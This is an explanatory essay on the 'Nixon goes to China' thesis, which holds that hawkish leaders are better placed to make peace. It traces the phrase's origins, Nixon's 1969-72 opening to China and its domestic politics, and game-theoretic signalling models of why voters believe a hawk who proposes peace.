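# The "Nixon goes to China" thesis: are hawkish leaders better placed to make peace?

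## What the thesis claims and where the phrase comes from

The "Nixon goes to China" thesis holds that a leader with a reputation for hostility to a rival state can make peace with it more easily than a leader with a reputation for conciliation. The name comes from US president Richard Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism but flew to Beijing in February 1972 to meet Mao Zedong, the leader of a communist state that the United States did not recognise. People also use the phrase in domestic politics when the party that seemed least likely to carry out a reform does so. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have turned the idea into formal models and tested it on voters, treaties and the records of past leaders.

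In May 1988, the New York Times columnist Russell Baker asked why better relations with communists seemed to require "conservative Red-baiters in the White House" (a red-baiter attacks political opponents as communists or friends of communists). Ronald Reagan had entered office as a fierce opponent of the Soviet Union and was leaving it as a partner of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Michael Goldfien, in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), starts from Baker's question and adds the difficulty that Gorbachev had no reputation for toughness towards the West. He wanted cooperation and acted like it, and the Cold War still ended.

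### The terms

A hawk is a leader or party known to favour confrontation or coercion towards a rival state, as Reagan was when he took office. A dove, such as Gorbachev, is known to favour cooperation and compromise. Both words describe a reputation, which can differ from what a leader privately wants, though Goldfien assumes that the two usually match.

Leaders can be hard to classify as hawks or doves. In the Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* (2022), the historian Pete Millwood retells the popular version of the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s, in which the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat were both "notorious hardliners". Goldfien counts Begin as a hawk but Sadat as a dove. If observers can choose the labels after peace is made, they can credit almost any peace to a hawk, so a fair test has to fix the labels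 beforehand.

Leaders act against type when they choose the policy that people least expect from them, given their reputation. Reagan did this when he pursued arms control, and a dove does it by ordering air strikes.

Rapprochement means establishing working relations between states that have been rivals. The states need not become friends. Egypt and Israel, for example, have kept their 1979 treaty for decades with very little warmth. Goldfien uses "rivalry" only for pairs of states with frequent military crises, little diplomatic contact, large unsettled disputes and lasting antagonism, so a trade quarrel between allies does not count.

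Credibility here means how far a leader's own public believes the claim that a deal serves the country. In most writing on international politics, it means how far a foreign government believes a threat or a promise. Imagine two presidents who recommend the same arms treaty. One, a hawk, spent twenty years in the Senate voting against such treaties, and the other, a dove, voted for every one of them. Voters cannot read the intelligence reports behind the recommendation, but they learn more from it when it comes from the hawk, because something must have overcome the hawk's dislike of treaties, whereas the dove would probably have recommended the treaty anyway.

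Motivation is how much a leader wants cooperation for its own sake. Mike Mansfield, who led the Senate Democrats in Nixon's time, was highly motivated to cooperate with China; according to the Wilson Center account, he was seeking a visit as early as 1969. Goldfien sees a trade-off in which reluctance makes a hawk believable but also less likely to propose anything, while a dove's eagerness to talk gives voters a reason for doubt. The hawk's advantage is any extra domestic support a hawk gets, compared with a dove, for the same conciliatory policy.

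### From a press line to a proverb

An early version of the saying comes from Nixon himself, before there was any trip to discuss. In April 1971 China received an American table tennis team, which began what newspapers called ping-pong diplomacy. On 15 April Nixon telephoned Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who had just been talking to a Newsweek journalist. The White House taped the call, and Hughes, Garrity and colleagues give the transcript in *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 15 April 1971*. Nixon hoped Kissinger had mentioned that "no Democrat could have done it", and Kissinger said he had. Nixon added that he could do it because "the hawks trust me", and asked whether Kissinger had made that point to a few people. Hughes, Garrity and colleagues date the idea that only Nixon could go to China to that month. In the same call Nixon laughed at Soviet alarm over the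 team's visit, because the United States had no relations with the Chinese at all.

So at or near its origin, the thesis was something Nixon wanted reporters to write about him. That doesn't make it false, but later press comment is weaker as independent evidence because some of it may repeat the White House's own line. In July 1971, after Nixon announced on television that he would visit China, Time wrote that his anti-communist credentials left him "far less vulnerable than a liberal Democratic President would be".

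Writers usually quote Mansfield's remark to U.S. News & World Report that "only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon, could have made this break and gotten ..." The University of Montana, which keeps Mansfield's papers, lists the interview under 1971 as "A Size-up of President Nixon", and the magazine's issue is dated 6 December. Mansfield said he had already heard the idea from others. The short form, *Only a "Nixon" Could Go to China*, was the magazine's heading for that part of the interview, not Mansfield's wording.

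Millwood, whose Wilson Center essay treats "only Nixon" as a myth, suggests two reasons for Mansfield's remark. Mansfield had entered the Senate when Republicans were blaming the Democratic president Harry Truman for the "loss of China" to the communists, and the memory probably stayed with him. He also wholeheartedly supported the opening to China and wanted Nixon to have the credit.

The three comments from 1971 differ in strength. Nixon told Kissinger that a Democrat could not have done it. Time wrote that a Democrat would have been more exposed to attack, and Mansfield was talking about who could survive the attempt politically. The proverb kept the word "only" and so makes the strongest claim, which a single successful dove is enough to refute. Most of the research is about the milder question of whether a hawk has an easier time than a dove, and by how much.

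The idea was familiar enough to parody by the time Nixon was in China. On 25 February 1972, The Harvard Crimson's *Another Nixon* imagined that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon had beaten in 1968, was the president being welcomed in Beijing. In the sketch, a defeated Nixon gives an interview from his house in California. He says he has no great objection to the policy, only to its style, but then calls Humphrey's visit to a revolutionary opera a concession and hints that the country may soon want a new leader. The parody contains an explanation for the thesis that doesn't depend on whom voters believe. Nixon would have criticized the trip if Humphrey had made it, so a hawkish president has one fewer critic to deal with.

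The saying then circulated without attribution. In *Only Nixon could go to China*, a post to a scholars' mailing list, Fred Shapiro (2001), the editor of a Yale dictionary of quotations, called the line proverbial and doubted that anyone could trace who coined it. The earliest appearance he gave from the news database Nexis was a New York Times article of 29 December 1984. The magazine heading from thirteen years earlier shows that the saying is older, so the 1984 date mainly reflects the limits of the database.

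A film prompted the question. *Star Trek VI: The Undiscovered Country* opened on 6 December 1991, twenty years to the day after the date on Mansfield's interview. Its plot is a thinly disguised version of the end of the Cold War, in which Captain Kirk, whose son was killed by Klingons, has to escort the Klingon chancellor to peace talks. *Star Trek VI at 20*, an appreciation on the series' official site, confirms that the alien officer Spock cites "Only Nixon could go to China" as a proverb of his own planet, Vulcan. The joke depends on the audience already knowing the line. Two decades later, Tom Switzer described it in National Review as part of the "Anglosphere's political lexicon", though he too called the notion behind it a myth.

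By then, the idea was also applied outside foreign policy. A review in the Canadian C2C Journal states a general "Nixon Goes to China Rule", by which the politician who seems least likely to do a thing will find it easiest. Its example is Stephen Harper, a conservative from Alberta who championed the nationhood of Québec. Americans often mention Bill Clinton, a Democrat who signed a law cutting back welfare in 1996. An Australian example is John Howard, a conservative who tightened gun laws that same year. The economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, treated free-market reforms by populist parties and steps towards peace by hawks as the same phenomenon. In their model, popular support for a policy depends on which politician proposes it, so the same measure can succeed or fail depending on its proposer. They looked for the conditions under which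 an unlikely proposal improves a governing party's prospects at the next election, which implies that it does not always do so.

The Canadian rule leaves out any such conditions and is too strong. Lyndon Johnson, a Texan, pushed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through Congress and correctly expected that his party would lose white voters in the South as a result. Being an unlikely champion may have helped him pass the law, but it did not prevent that loss. The popular lists of examples are also slanted, since nobody quotes the proverb about a hawk who never tried to make peace.

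### Four claims in one saying

People who say that it takes a Nixon to go to China may mean any of the following, and often mean several at once:

- Hawks can sell a deal at home more easily than doves can.
- Hawks are more likely than doves to attempt a deal.
- Rival governments prefer to deal with hawks.
- Deals made by hawks last longer.

Each of these can be true or false whatever the truth of the others.

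The claim about selling is that a hawk is more likely than a dove to win approval for the same peace deal. This could be true even if no hawk ever proposed one, and Goldfien thinks that hawks are often unwilling to make peace although they are able to. As a hypothetical example, suppose that hawks win approval for 80% of the agreements they bring home and doves for 50%, but that only 30% of hawks ever try, compared with 60% of doves. Out of 100 hawks and 100 doves, 24 hawks and 30 doves would deliver a deal, so doves would make peace more often even though hawks are much better at selling it.

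Whether hawks try to make peace less often than doves is a separate factual question, and there is an argument that they don't. Goldfien cites work by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who argues that diplomacy lets a hawkish party move towards the centre, where the votes are. A dove may have the opposite incentive, to act tough so as not to seem soft. A hawk who doesn't value compromise can therefore still have a selfish reason to seek it, and researchers use formal models to try to work out when that reason is strong enough.

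Mao is the usual example of a rival who prefers hawks. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972) records him telling Nixon "I like rightists" and that he was "comparatively happy" when such people came to power. Goldfien combines this with another line from the same meeting, that "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about", and attributes both to Mao, but in the memorandum the second line is Nixon's. Coming from Mao, it would be a rival's testimony that hawks make good partners because they can win their own country's support, but Nixon was repeating the sales pitch of April 1971.

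Mao may have liked the right for another reason, its distrust of the Soviet Union. Kissinger at once suggested that the American left was pro-Soviet and would not encourage a move towards China, and Mao answered "Exactly that." China and the Soviet Union were by then bitter enemies, so an American who distrusted Moscow was useful to Beijing whether or not he could win over American voters. Mao also said that if the Democrats returned to office, China could not avoid contacting them, which suggests he did not insist on dealing with hawks. A rival can also have good reasons to want a dove. Goldfien points to two recent studies in which doves are more attractive partners because they are sincerely committed to diplomacy. One study looks at foreign governments and the other at foreign publics.

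A deal's popularity when it is signed is weak evidence of how long it will last. A hawk's agreement may be safer because the people most inclined to tear it up belong to the hawk's own party, or it may be weaker because the leader who made it never much wanted it and loses interest when conditions change. When Donald Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in June 2018, commentators immediately compared him to Nixon. Trump had threatened North Korea with destruction the year before, but he was willing to try for a deal, and Kim was willing to meet him. Their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement.

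Goldfien argues that a hard reputation helps a leader sell a deal because it reassures people who know less about the rival than the leader does and who could block the deal, or remove the leader, if they distrusted it. The advantage therefore depends on someone at home having that power, a condition the proverb leaves out. Where nobody does, a leader can sign without convincing anyone, so a dove is at no disadvantage.

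## Nixon's opening to China, 1969–1972

Nixon did not need Congress's approval to fly to Beijing. But voters could punish him for it in November 1972, and the conservative Republicans who supplied much of his party's money and campaign labour could do so sooner. He had spent more than twenty years earning those conservatives' trust. He made his name in 1948 by pursuing Alger Hiss, a former State Department official whom an ex-communist had accused of spying for the Soviet Union. He won a Senate seat in 1950 by painting his opponent as soft on communism, then served for eight years as vice president to Dwight Eisenhower, whose administration refused to recognise Mao's government, trade with China or let Americans travel there.

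In *Asia After Viet Nam*, his 1967 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Nixon wrote that "we simply cannot afford to leave China forever outside the family of nations". For the near term, however, he opposed recognising Beijing, admitting it to the United Nations or plying it with offers of trade, and he wanted to put off any dialogue until China's non-communist neighbours were too strong to be tempting targets. Admirers later quoted the line about the family of nations as a forecast of his trip to China, but the historian Niall Ferguson maintains that the article is not about an opening to China at all.

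*With Fear and Favor*, Jeffrey Crean's 2017 dissertation on how American policy towards China changed, found that the conservative activist Tom Charles Huston read it in 1968 as a defence of existing policy. Huston sent a copy to Marvin Liebman, who organised the campaign to keep Beijing out of the United Nations. Nixon therefore took office with his reputation as a hawk on China intact, and the label predates the opening.

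### From secret messages to the Shanghai Communiqué

Nixon had Kissinger start a review of China policy on 1 February 1969, twelve days after the inauguration. The first public steps were small enough to reverse. From July, scholars, journalists and a few other groups could use American passports to visit China, and travellers could buy up to $100 of Chinese goods. In November Nixon suspended the naval patrols that had run in the Taiwan Strait since the Korean War.

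The private messages went through leaders on good terms with Beijing. The Institute of Current World Affairs' *The ping heard round the world* (2026) describes three channels: Charles de Gaulle in France, Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania and Yahya Khan in Pakistan. American and Chinese diplomats also had an open channel in Warsaw, where they had met on and off since the 1950s. In February 1970 China offered to receive a presidential envoy, but it called off the talks that spring after American troops invaded Cambodia. China responded better to a letter that Nixon sent through Yahya Khan later that year. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, said it was the first message to come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head".

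Three months after the table tennis visit of April 1971, Kissinger flew to Pakistan, pretended to have a stomach illness, and left for Beijing before dawn on 9 July in a Pakistani airliner. A part-time correspondent of The Daily Telegraph learned at the airport where Kissinger was going and sent the story to London, but according to Fleet Street legend, his editor decided that he must be drunk. Zhou offered an invitation for Nixon as soon as he and Kissinger began their talks, and Nixon announced the invitation on television on 15 July.

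Nixon arrived in China on 21 February 1972, and at the end of the week the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué. In it they listed their disagreements, renounced hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and promised to work towards normal relations. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regarded Taiwan as part of China, and did not challenge that view. The Nixon Foundation describes this as affirming that Taiwan is part of China, which is stronger than the communiqué's wording. The United States also declared an interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves and set an ultimate objective of withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan, but gave no date.

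After Nixon's 1972 visit, the United States kept its embassy in Taipei, still recognised Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists as the government of China, and remained bound by a 1954 treaty to defend Taiwan. Nixon had put off ending these ties, the concession most likely to lose him support at home.

### The revolt on the right

Nixon had told Kissinger that the hawks trusted him, but within two weeks of the announcement, twelve prominent conservatives led by William F. Buckley, the editor of National Review, suspended their support for the administration. TIME's *The Right Wing v. Nixon* reported that welfare reform, deficits and defence cuts had already strained their loyalty, and that for many China was the final straw. Buckley told Kissinger by telephone that China had been the "catalyst". William Loeb, who published New Hampshire's most popular newspaper and had recently dined at the White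 House, called the proposed visit "immoral, indecent, insane". In September the student group Young Americans for Freedom also suspended its support. The Ripon Society (1971), an organisation of liberal Republicans, noticed that the students copied the wording of Buckley's statement but left out its expression of personal respect.

Conservatives who held office were quieter. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, urged Young Americans for Freedom not to oppose the trip. Senator John Tower of Texas, who had long supported Chiang, muted his criticism. Crean leaves open whether Reagan acted from conviction, ambition, or gratitude for a call warning him before the broadcast. Any of these motives would have helped Nixon, but only conviction would count as trust in his judgement. Gratitude and ambition would have had as much to do with Nixon being a Republican president as with his being a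 hawk.

The rebels' candidate was John Ashbrook, an Ohio congressman who entered the Republican primaries on 29 December 1971 with the slogan "No Left Turns". The American Conservative's *When Conservatives Tried to Throw Out Richard Nixon* recounts that he campaigned hardest in New Hampshire, where Loeb's paper backed him, and hoped for 10% of the vote. In the primary there on 7 March 1972, little more than a week after Nixon's return from China, he got 9.7%. Pete McCloskey, who challenged Nixon from the left over the Vietnam War, got 19.8%. Ashbrook's best result was 9.8% in California. Across all the primaries he took 5.0% to Nixon's 86.9%, and by August he had endorsed the president.

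The newspaper Human Events read Ashbrook's results as a sign that Nixon might lose New York and California, while the Ripon Society (1972) found them unimpressive. Nixon won 49 states in November, including both of these. Ashbrook's vote is a rough measure of anger over China, because it includes Republicans who mainly objected to deficits or wage controls and leaves out some who disliked the trip but wouldn't waste a vote on a little-known congressman with hardly any money.

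Nixon did make some concessions in return for this loyalty. Vice President Spiro Agnew, a favourite of the right, met Buckley in December and promised a much larger defence budget. The White House also offered to keep Agnew on the ticket if Ashbrook stayed out of the race, and kept him even though Ashbrook ran. The American Conservative links Nixon's veto of a national childcare bill that month to pressure from the right. Nixon's reputation as a hawk did not free him from having to make concessions to conservatives, but they were modest for the reversal of a policy of more than twenty years.

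In July 1972 the Ripon Society quoted a Republican who had been defending the trip to party audiences by saying that "the man with access to all the facts" judged it necessary and that Nixon's basic philosophy had not changed. This argument hints at why ordinary Republicans may have trusted Nixon, and it is close to the theory of why voters believe a hawk. But one speaker's talking point doesn't show how many listeners it persuaded.

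### Why the Democrats kept quiet

Senator Edward Kennedy, the early favourite for the Democratic nomination, had called for normal relations with Beijing in a speech in March 1969. After Nixon's announcement he said nothing for several days. Charles Colson, a White House aide, pointed out the silence to newspaper columnists until Kennedy issued a statement of support. Colson told the president that "it must have pained him to do it". McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, telephoned Kissinger to say he was jealous.

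A few senior Democrats objected. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, doubted that Nixon could hold his own against Zhou, and the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman worried about offending the Soviet Union. But most of the party could hardly attack a policy it had been recommending. Because most Democrats favoured the opening and Republican officeholders stayed loyal to Nixon, its critics had neither party behind them. That alone would have protected Nixon, even if no voter had trusted his word more than a Democrat's.

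### What Americans thought

In the mid-1950s, TIME reported a Gallup poll in which 79% of Americans opposed letting Communist China into the United Nations and 8% favoured it. Opinion had turned by the time Nixon announced his trip. *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today* (Kafura, 2022) collects surveys from before and after the announcement. Together with figures from Gallup's *Nixon's China Visit Was a Game Changer* and from Crean, these surveys show steady majorities for better relations.

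| Date | View | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | Wanted friendlier relations with Communist China | 70% | Kafura |
| July 1971 | Called Nixon's planned visit a good thing | 66% | Kafura |
| August 1971 | Wanted to recognise Communist China | 59% | Kafura |
| October 1971 | Approved of the coming visit | 68% | Crean |
| October 1971 | Worried that Nixon could "get fooled and trapped" | 52% | Crean |
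| March 1972 | Expected the visit to help world peace | 68% | Gallup |
| August 1972 | Rated the visit positively | 70% | Kafura |

Kafura concludes that the public was already receptive to an opening to China when Nixon made it. Nixon, though, told Colson on 14 April 1971 that "people are against Communist China period" and cited White House polling, according to *Getting to Know You*, Clayton Dube's chronology of the opening. The May survey came just after the table tennis tour, so some of the warmth it recorded may have been new. But National Security Council staff had already advised in March that the public would accept Beijing's admission to the United Nations, provided that Washington did not seem to abandon Taiwan.

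The visit raised Nixon's popularity less than its fame suggests. His approval rating rose from 49% in January 1972 to 53% just before he left and 56% after he came back. An essay in The Diplomat (2021) argues that the television pictures from Beijing mattered more than the communiqué because they helped Americans see China as more than a threat. Gallup polls partly support this. The share of Americans who described the Chinese as hardworking rose from 37% in 1966 to 74% in March 1972, and the share who called them honest rose from almost zero to 20%. But the surveys were six years apart, so the change can't all be attributed to the pictures.

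The most telling figure for the thesis may be the 52% of the public who feared that the Chinese would trick Nixon, even though he was a famous anti-communist. More people would plausibly have had that fear about a Democrat, but no pollster seems to have asked. The polls therefore show that Nixon's policy was popular, but not how much of that popularity came from his being a hawk.

### Explanations that need no hawk

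Crean thinks the opening to China was popular because Americans were afraid of China. From the early 1960s, polls found that they considered it a greater danger to world peace than the Soviet Union. At first this fear was a reason to isolate the communists in the hope that they would fall, but once people concluded that the regime would last, it became a reason to talk to China before it grew stronger. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, argued in a 1963 speech that the regime was there to stay, and the press received the speech well. In 1966 leading China scholars told a Senate committee that the policy of isolation should change, and their slogan, "containment without isolation", soon had supporters in both parties.

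Crean concedes that no pollster asked about both fear of China and support for contact in the same survey. This weakens his argument, because nobody can check whether the people who feared China were the ones who wanted to talk to it. He relies instead on the reasons that politicians, writers and citizens gave. There is firmer evidence that organised opposition had faded, so Nixon did not have to overcome it at its strongest. In September 1969 he told Kissinger to meet Walter Judd, a former congressman and a leader of the China Lobby, as people called Chiang's American supporters. By the spring of 1971 Judd could not get his calls returned, and a White House aide recommended "a brief non-substantive reply".

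The split between China and the Soviet Union gave Washington and Beijing a strategic motive to improve relations. Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought along the Ussuri River in March 1969, and Kissinger came home from Beijing in July 1971 convinced that the Chinese were "scared to death of the Russians". *Building trust between enemies* (Nien-chung Chang Liao, 2012) treats the opening as one of five cases in which rivals came to trust each other. In its model, a common enemy or a shortage of resources gives two rivals a reason to cooperate. They then exchange costly signals, meaning gestures that an insincere government would be unwilling to make, and the less vulnerable state usually goes first. Nixon's early moves fit this pattern, but a dove could have made them just as well.

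The Soviet threat is a convincing motive for China. It explains less about Nixon's decision, because he ordered his review of China policy a month before the Sino-Soviet border fighting started. When he defended the opening in public, he talked mostly about how powerful China would be in ten or fifteen years. The border war probably affected the timing of the opening more than his decision to pursue it.

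Mao's remark that he liked rightists is weak evidence that Nixon's reputation mattered in Beijing, because he made it after Nixon had arrived, in a conversation full of compliments. He also joked that he had voted for Nixon. Later in the conversation, according to the White House memorandum, Mao recalled the eight years of Republican government under Eisenhower and supposed that the Americans "hadn't thought things out" at the time. Zhou blamed Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Both men knew from experience that the United States could be more hostile with the right in power. When Mao explained what had changed, he mentioned the talks in Warsaw, the table tennis, and his own decision to stop insisting that major disputes be settled before minor ones. The cases of Camp David and the end of the Cold War address why foreign leaders might still prefer to deal with hawks.

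Secrecy also protected the opening. In February 1971 Huston, by then the conservatives' ally in the White House, passed on their worries about China. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told him to assure them that there was "absolutely no cause for alarm". By the time they learned otherwise, Nixon had publicly accepted the invitation, and they could have stopped him only by making him go back on it. Any president can keep such a secret, whatever his reputation, but some heads of government cannot. The Japanese ambassador, whose government Nixon had not consulted, said that a prime minister in Tokyo would have had to discuss such a plan with his party and cabinet, and it would have leaked.

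Nixon was the first to go partly because the White House also made sure that no Democrat went before him. In April 1971, ten days before offering to receive an American envoy, Zhou invited Senator Mike Mansfield, a Democrat who was willing to go. Kissinger advised Nixon to "hold him off", and in Beijing he asked Zhou not to welcome any members of Congress until after the president's visit.

### Could Johnson or Humphrey have gone?

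Lyndon Johnson almost certainly could not have made the trip, mainly for reasons other than his reputation. He was not a dove, since he had sent half a million troops to fight a Chinese ally in Vietnam. From 1966 Mao was busy with the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within his party and state, which temporarily shut down even the talks in Warsaw. Mao told Nixon that the Chinese had not been happy with Johnson, and that Yahya Khan had compared Johnson to a gangster. Crean finds that officials under Johnson and Nixon worked from much the same assumptions about China, and that the time was never right under Johnson. He also guesses that Nixon would have continued Eisenhower's policy of hostility if he had won the presidency in 1960. If that is correct, Nixon would have kept China isolated ten years earlier despite having the same hawkish reputation.

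Hubert Humphrey is the better comparison, because he lost the 1968 election by less than one percentage point and would have governed in the same years. He would have faced the same border war and the same shift in public opinion. In December 1968 three China scholars sent Nixon an unsolicited plan that combined small public steps with secret contacts, much as Nixon later did, and they would surely have sent it to Humphrey had he won.

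Republicans would not have shown a President Humphrey the restraint they showed Nixon. On 25 October 1971, with Kissinger in Beijing, the United Nations voted by 76 to 35 to seat the communists and expel Chiang's government. Reagan telephoned Nixon, a president of his own party, the next day and privately urged him to stop taking part in United Nations votes. If Humphrey had been president, Reagan could have complained in public, and the expulsion would have given new support to the old charge that Democrats had lost China. Humphrey could probably have opened talks and perhaps sent an envoy, but a televised visit to Mao in an election year, four months after Taiwan's expulsion, would have been much more politically dangerous for him than for Nixon.

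Nixon left office without recognising the People's Republic of China, and it was a Democrat, Jimmy Carter, who did so. Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in 1974, put off recognition while Reagan challenged him for the Republican nomination. In December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise the People's Republic on 1 January 1979, break off official relations with Taiwan and end its defence treaty with Taiwan after a year's notice.

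Carter's decision met strong resistance in Congress. The Senate had voted 94 to 0 that summer to ask for consultation before any change to the treaty, but Carter told congressional leaders of his decision only hours before he announced it. Senator Barry Goldwater sued to save the treaty, and the case reached the Supreme Court, which ordered it dismissed. Although Carter's own party controlled both houses, Congress also rewrote his bill on unofficial relations with Taiwan. The resulting Taiwan Relations Act provided for sales of defensive weapons and declared that any use of force against the island would be of grave concern to the United States. It passed by 339 to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate, margins large enough to override a veto.

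Carter could build on Nixon's opening, so his success doesn't prove that a Democrat could have started the process. Being a dove also doesn't explain all of his trouble in Congress, since Goldwater and Reagan would probably have fought a Republican who gave up the defense treaty with Taiwan. But Carter made a larger concession than Nixon had, and it lasted. Reagan talked during the 1980 campaign of restoring official relations with Taiwan, but as president he left recognition of Beijing in place.

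## Why voters believe a hawk who proposes peace

Voters learn more from one of the two imaginary presidents than from the other, even though both recommend the same arms treaty. This is because voters know less than the leader about whether the treaty is wise, and they can't tell whether a recommendation reflects the facts or only the leader's preferences.

### Advice from a biased source

Political scientists first developed this reasoning about advisers. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert studied how a rational decision maker should use advice that may be wrong. He found that, contrary to common sense, an adviser who already shares the decision maker's leaning is more useful than a neutral one under certain reasonable conditions, even if biased advice is no cheaper or easier to get.

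Suppose a president is inclined to bomb a rival's missile site and consults a general who has backed every air strike for twenty years. The president would learn very little from the general's approval, but should probably call off the strike if the general objects. A pacifist's objection would be much less informative, because a pacifist would object to any strike. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to three historical foreign policy decisions. Myers argues that unexpected advice from a biased source can alert leaders to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's advice cannot, which matters most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

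Voters are in much the same position as that president. They have to decide whether to support a deal on the advice of a leader whose bias they know.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how large the difference between a hawk and a dove could be. The figures here are an illustration and do not describe any real leader. Voters start with a belief of 0.4 that peace with a certain rival is wise. They think that a hawk would propose peace with probability 0.6 if it is wise and 0.05 if it isn't. For a dove, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6. After a proposal, voters take the probability that peace is wise and the leader proposes it, and divide it by the probability that the leader proposes it at all:

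- Hawk: (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.27 ≈ 0.89
- Dove: (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.38 / 0.74 ≈ 0.51

Voters who began as doubters become fairly sure that peace is wise if a hawk proposes it, but stay almost undecided if a dove does. The hawk, however, makes a proposal only 27% of the time, against 74% for the dove. Over 1,000 occasions, the numbers come out like this:

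| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals when peace is wise (400 occasions) | 240 | 380 |
| Proposals when peace is unwise (600 occasions) | 30 | 360 |
| All proposals | 270 | 740 |
| Share of proposals that are wise | 89% | 51% |
| Wise opportunities missed | 160 | 20 |

Voters find the hawk persuasive because a hawk who turns down bad deals has only a 0.05 chance of proposing peace when it is a mistake. Turning down wise deals makes the hawk less persuasive. If the hawk proposed only 30% of the wise deals instead of 60%, voters' belief that peace is wise after a proposal would fall to 0.8.

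Whether the difference in belief matters depends on how sure voters need to be. If they support any deal that is more likely than not to be wise, they accept both leaders' proposals, and the dove delivers more good agreements along with many more bad ones. If they want to be 60% sure, they accept all the hawk's proposals and reject all the dove's. By the same reasoning, doves are more convincing than hawks when they decline to make peace. If a dove makes no proposal, voters' belief that peace is wise drops from 40% to 8%, whereas if a hawk makes none, it drops only to 22%.

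*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) uses a model that quantifies the trade-off between how persuasive a recommendation is and how rare it is. A project has an uncertain benefit, equally likely to be anywhere between −t and t. An adviser with a known leaning *a*, positive for enthusiasts and negative for sceptics, recommends the project whenever the benefit plus the leaning is above zero. The chance of a recommendation is (t + a)/(2t), and the average benefit of a recommended project is (t − a)/2. If t is 10, a sceptic with a leaning of −6 recommends 20% of projects, and their average benefit is 8. An enthusiast with a leaning of +6 recommends 80% of projects, and their average benefit is 2.

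Letterie and Swank built the model to study policymakers who need a sceptical parliament's approval. A policymaker who wanted only information would do best with an adviser who shared their own leaning. But if the parliament is sceptical enough, the policymaker does better to choose someone closer to the parliament's middle member. That adviser will advise against the policy more often, but their support will carry more weight with the parliament. A dovish president could likewise put a known hawk in charge of the negotiations. Leaders who aren't hawks can therefore gain some of the hawk's advantage, provided that the hawk they appoint is free to say no.

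Real people do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 201 Americans guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of mostly blue balls. Before guessing, they could consult either a "blue" or a "red" expert. Some blue experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest always said blue. A blue expert who said red was therefore certainly right, much like a hawk who would never propose peace by mistake. Yet participants followed that message only 83% of the time. Their stated confidence also moved too little after reports that went against the expert's bias, and too much after reports that agreed with it.

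If voters make the same mistake, they give a hawk who proposes peace too little credit and a dove too much, and the real gap is narrower than the gap between 0.89 and 0.51. But guessing the colour of a ball is very different from judging a treaty, so survey experiments that describe actual hawks and doves are a better test.

### Cukierman and Tommasi's model

In the worked example, the leaders' habits are fixed. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, politicians instead choose what to propose, knowing that voters will draw conclusions from the proposal and that an election is coming. Their 1995 draft is about left-wing and right-wing parties, but in a footnote on Israeli politics they explain how to read the model as a dispute between hawks and doves.

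In one model, a hawkish party holds office, a dovish party is in opposition, and the median voter decides the election. Policy is a number, *x*, and a higher number means a tougher line towards the rival. The policy each voter likes best is the sum of a personal taste and γ (gamma), a number that represents circumstances and is the same for everyone. When γ is low, concessions are likely to bring peace, so everyone, including the hawks, wants a softer policy than usual. Gamma follows a bell curve centred on zero, so extreme circumstances are rare.

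A party's favourite policy also depends on γ, along with the party's well-known leaning and a shift, ε (epsilon), that comes from its internal politics, for example when a moderate faction gains ground. Parties value holding office, and a party in power also wants to carry out a policy close to its favourite.

The governing party learns γ and its own ε, then announces a policy. Voters see the announcement but not γ or ε. If the governing party wins the election, it has to carry out the policy it announced. If the opposition wins, it learns γ and chooses the policy it prefers. Neither party knows exactly where the median voter stands.

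In equilibrium, the governing party follows the rule

x = B + ½(γ + ε)

where B is a constant that depends on the party. The party thus passes on half of any change in its favourite policy. Voters know the rule and can work out the sum of γ and ε from the announcement, but they cannot tell the two apart. A softer line from the hawks might mean that peace has become possible, or that the moderates have won an argument inside the party. Voters' best estimate of γ is 2θ(x − B), where θ (theta) is the variance of γ divided by the variances of γ and ε added together. It measures how much of the variation in a party's proposals comes from circumstances.

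When a hawkish party softens its proposal by one unit, it moves one unit closer to the median voter, which wins it votes. Cukierman and Tommasi call this the Hotelling effect, after the economist Harold Hotelling, who explained why competitors drift towards the middle. But voters also take the proposal as a sign that peace is within reach, so they come to want a policy 2θ units softer. This expectation effect helps the doves, who would be softer still. The hawkish party gains votes overall only if 2θ is less than 1, which means that γ must vary less than ε.

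For example, if the variance of γ is 1 and that of ε is 3, then θ is ¼. When the hawks move one unit towards the voters, the voters move half a unit away, so the gap closes by half a unit. If the variances are swapped, θ is ¾ and the voters move one and a half units away. Softening would then lose the hawks votes, so they announce a policy even tougher than the one they want.

This condition does not fit well with the simple argument about persuasion. In the worked example, a hawk does best if voters are sure that the facts caused the proposal. In the election model, a hawkish party benefits from softening its own line only if voters attribute most of the change to the party's internal politics. If the party convinces them too thoroughly that peace is possible, they have a reason to vote for the doves.

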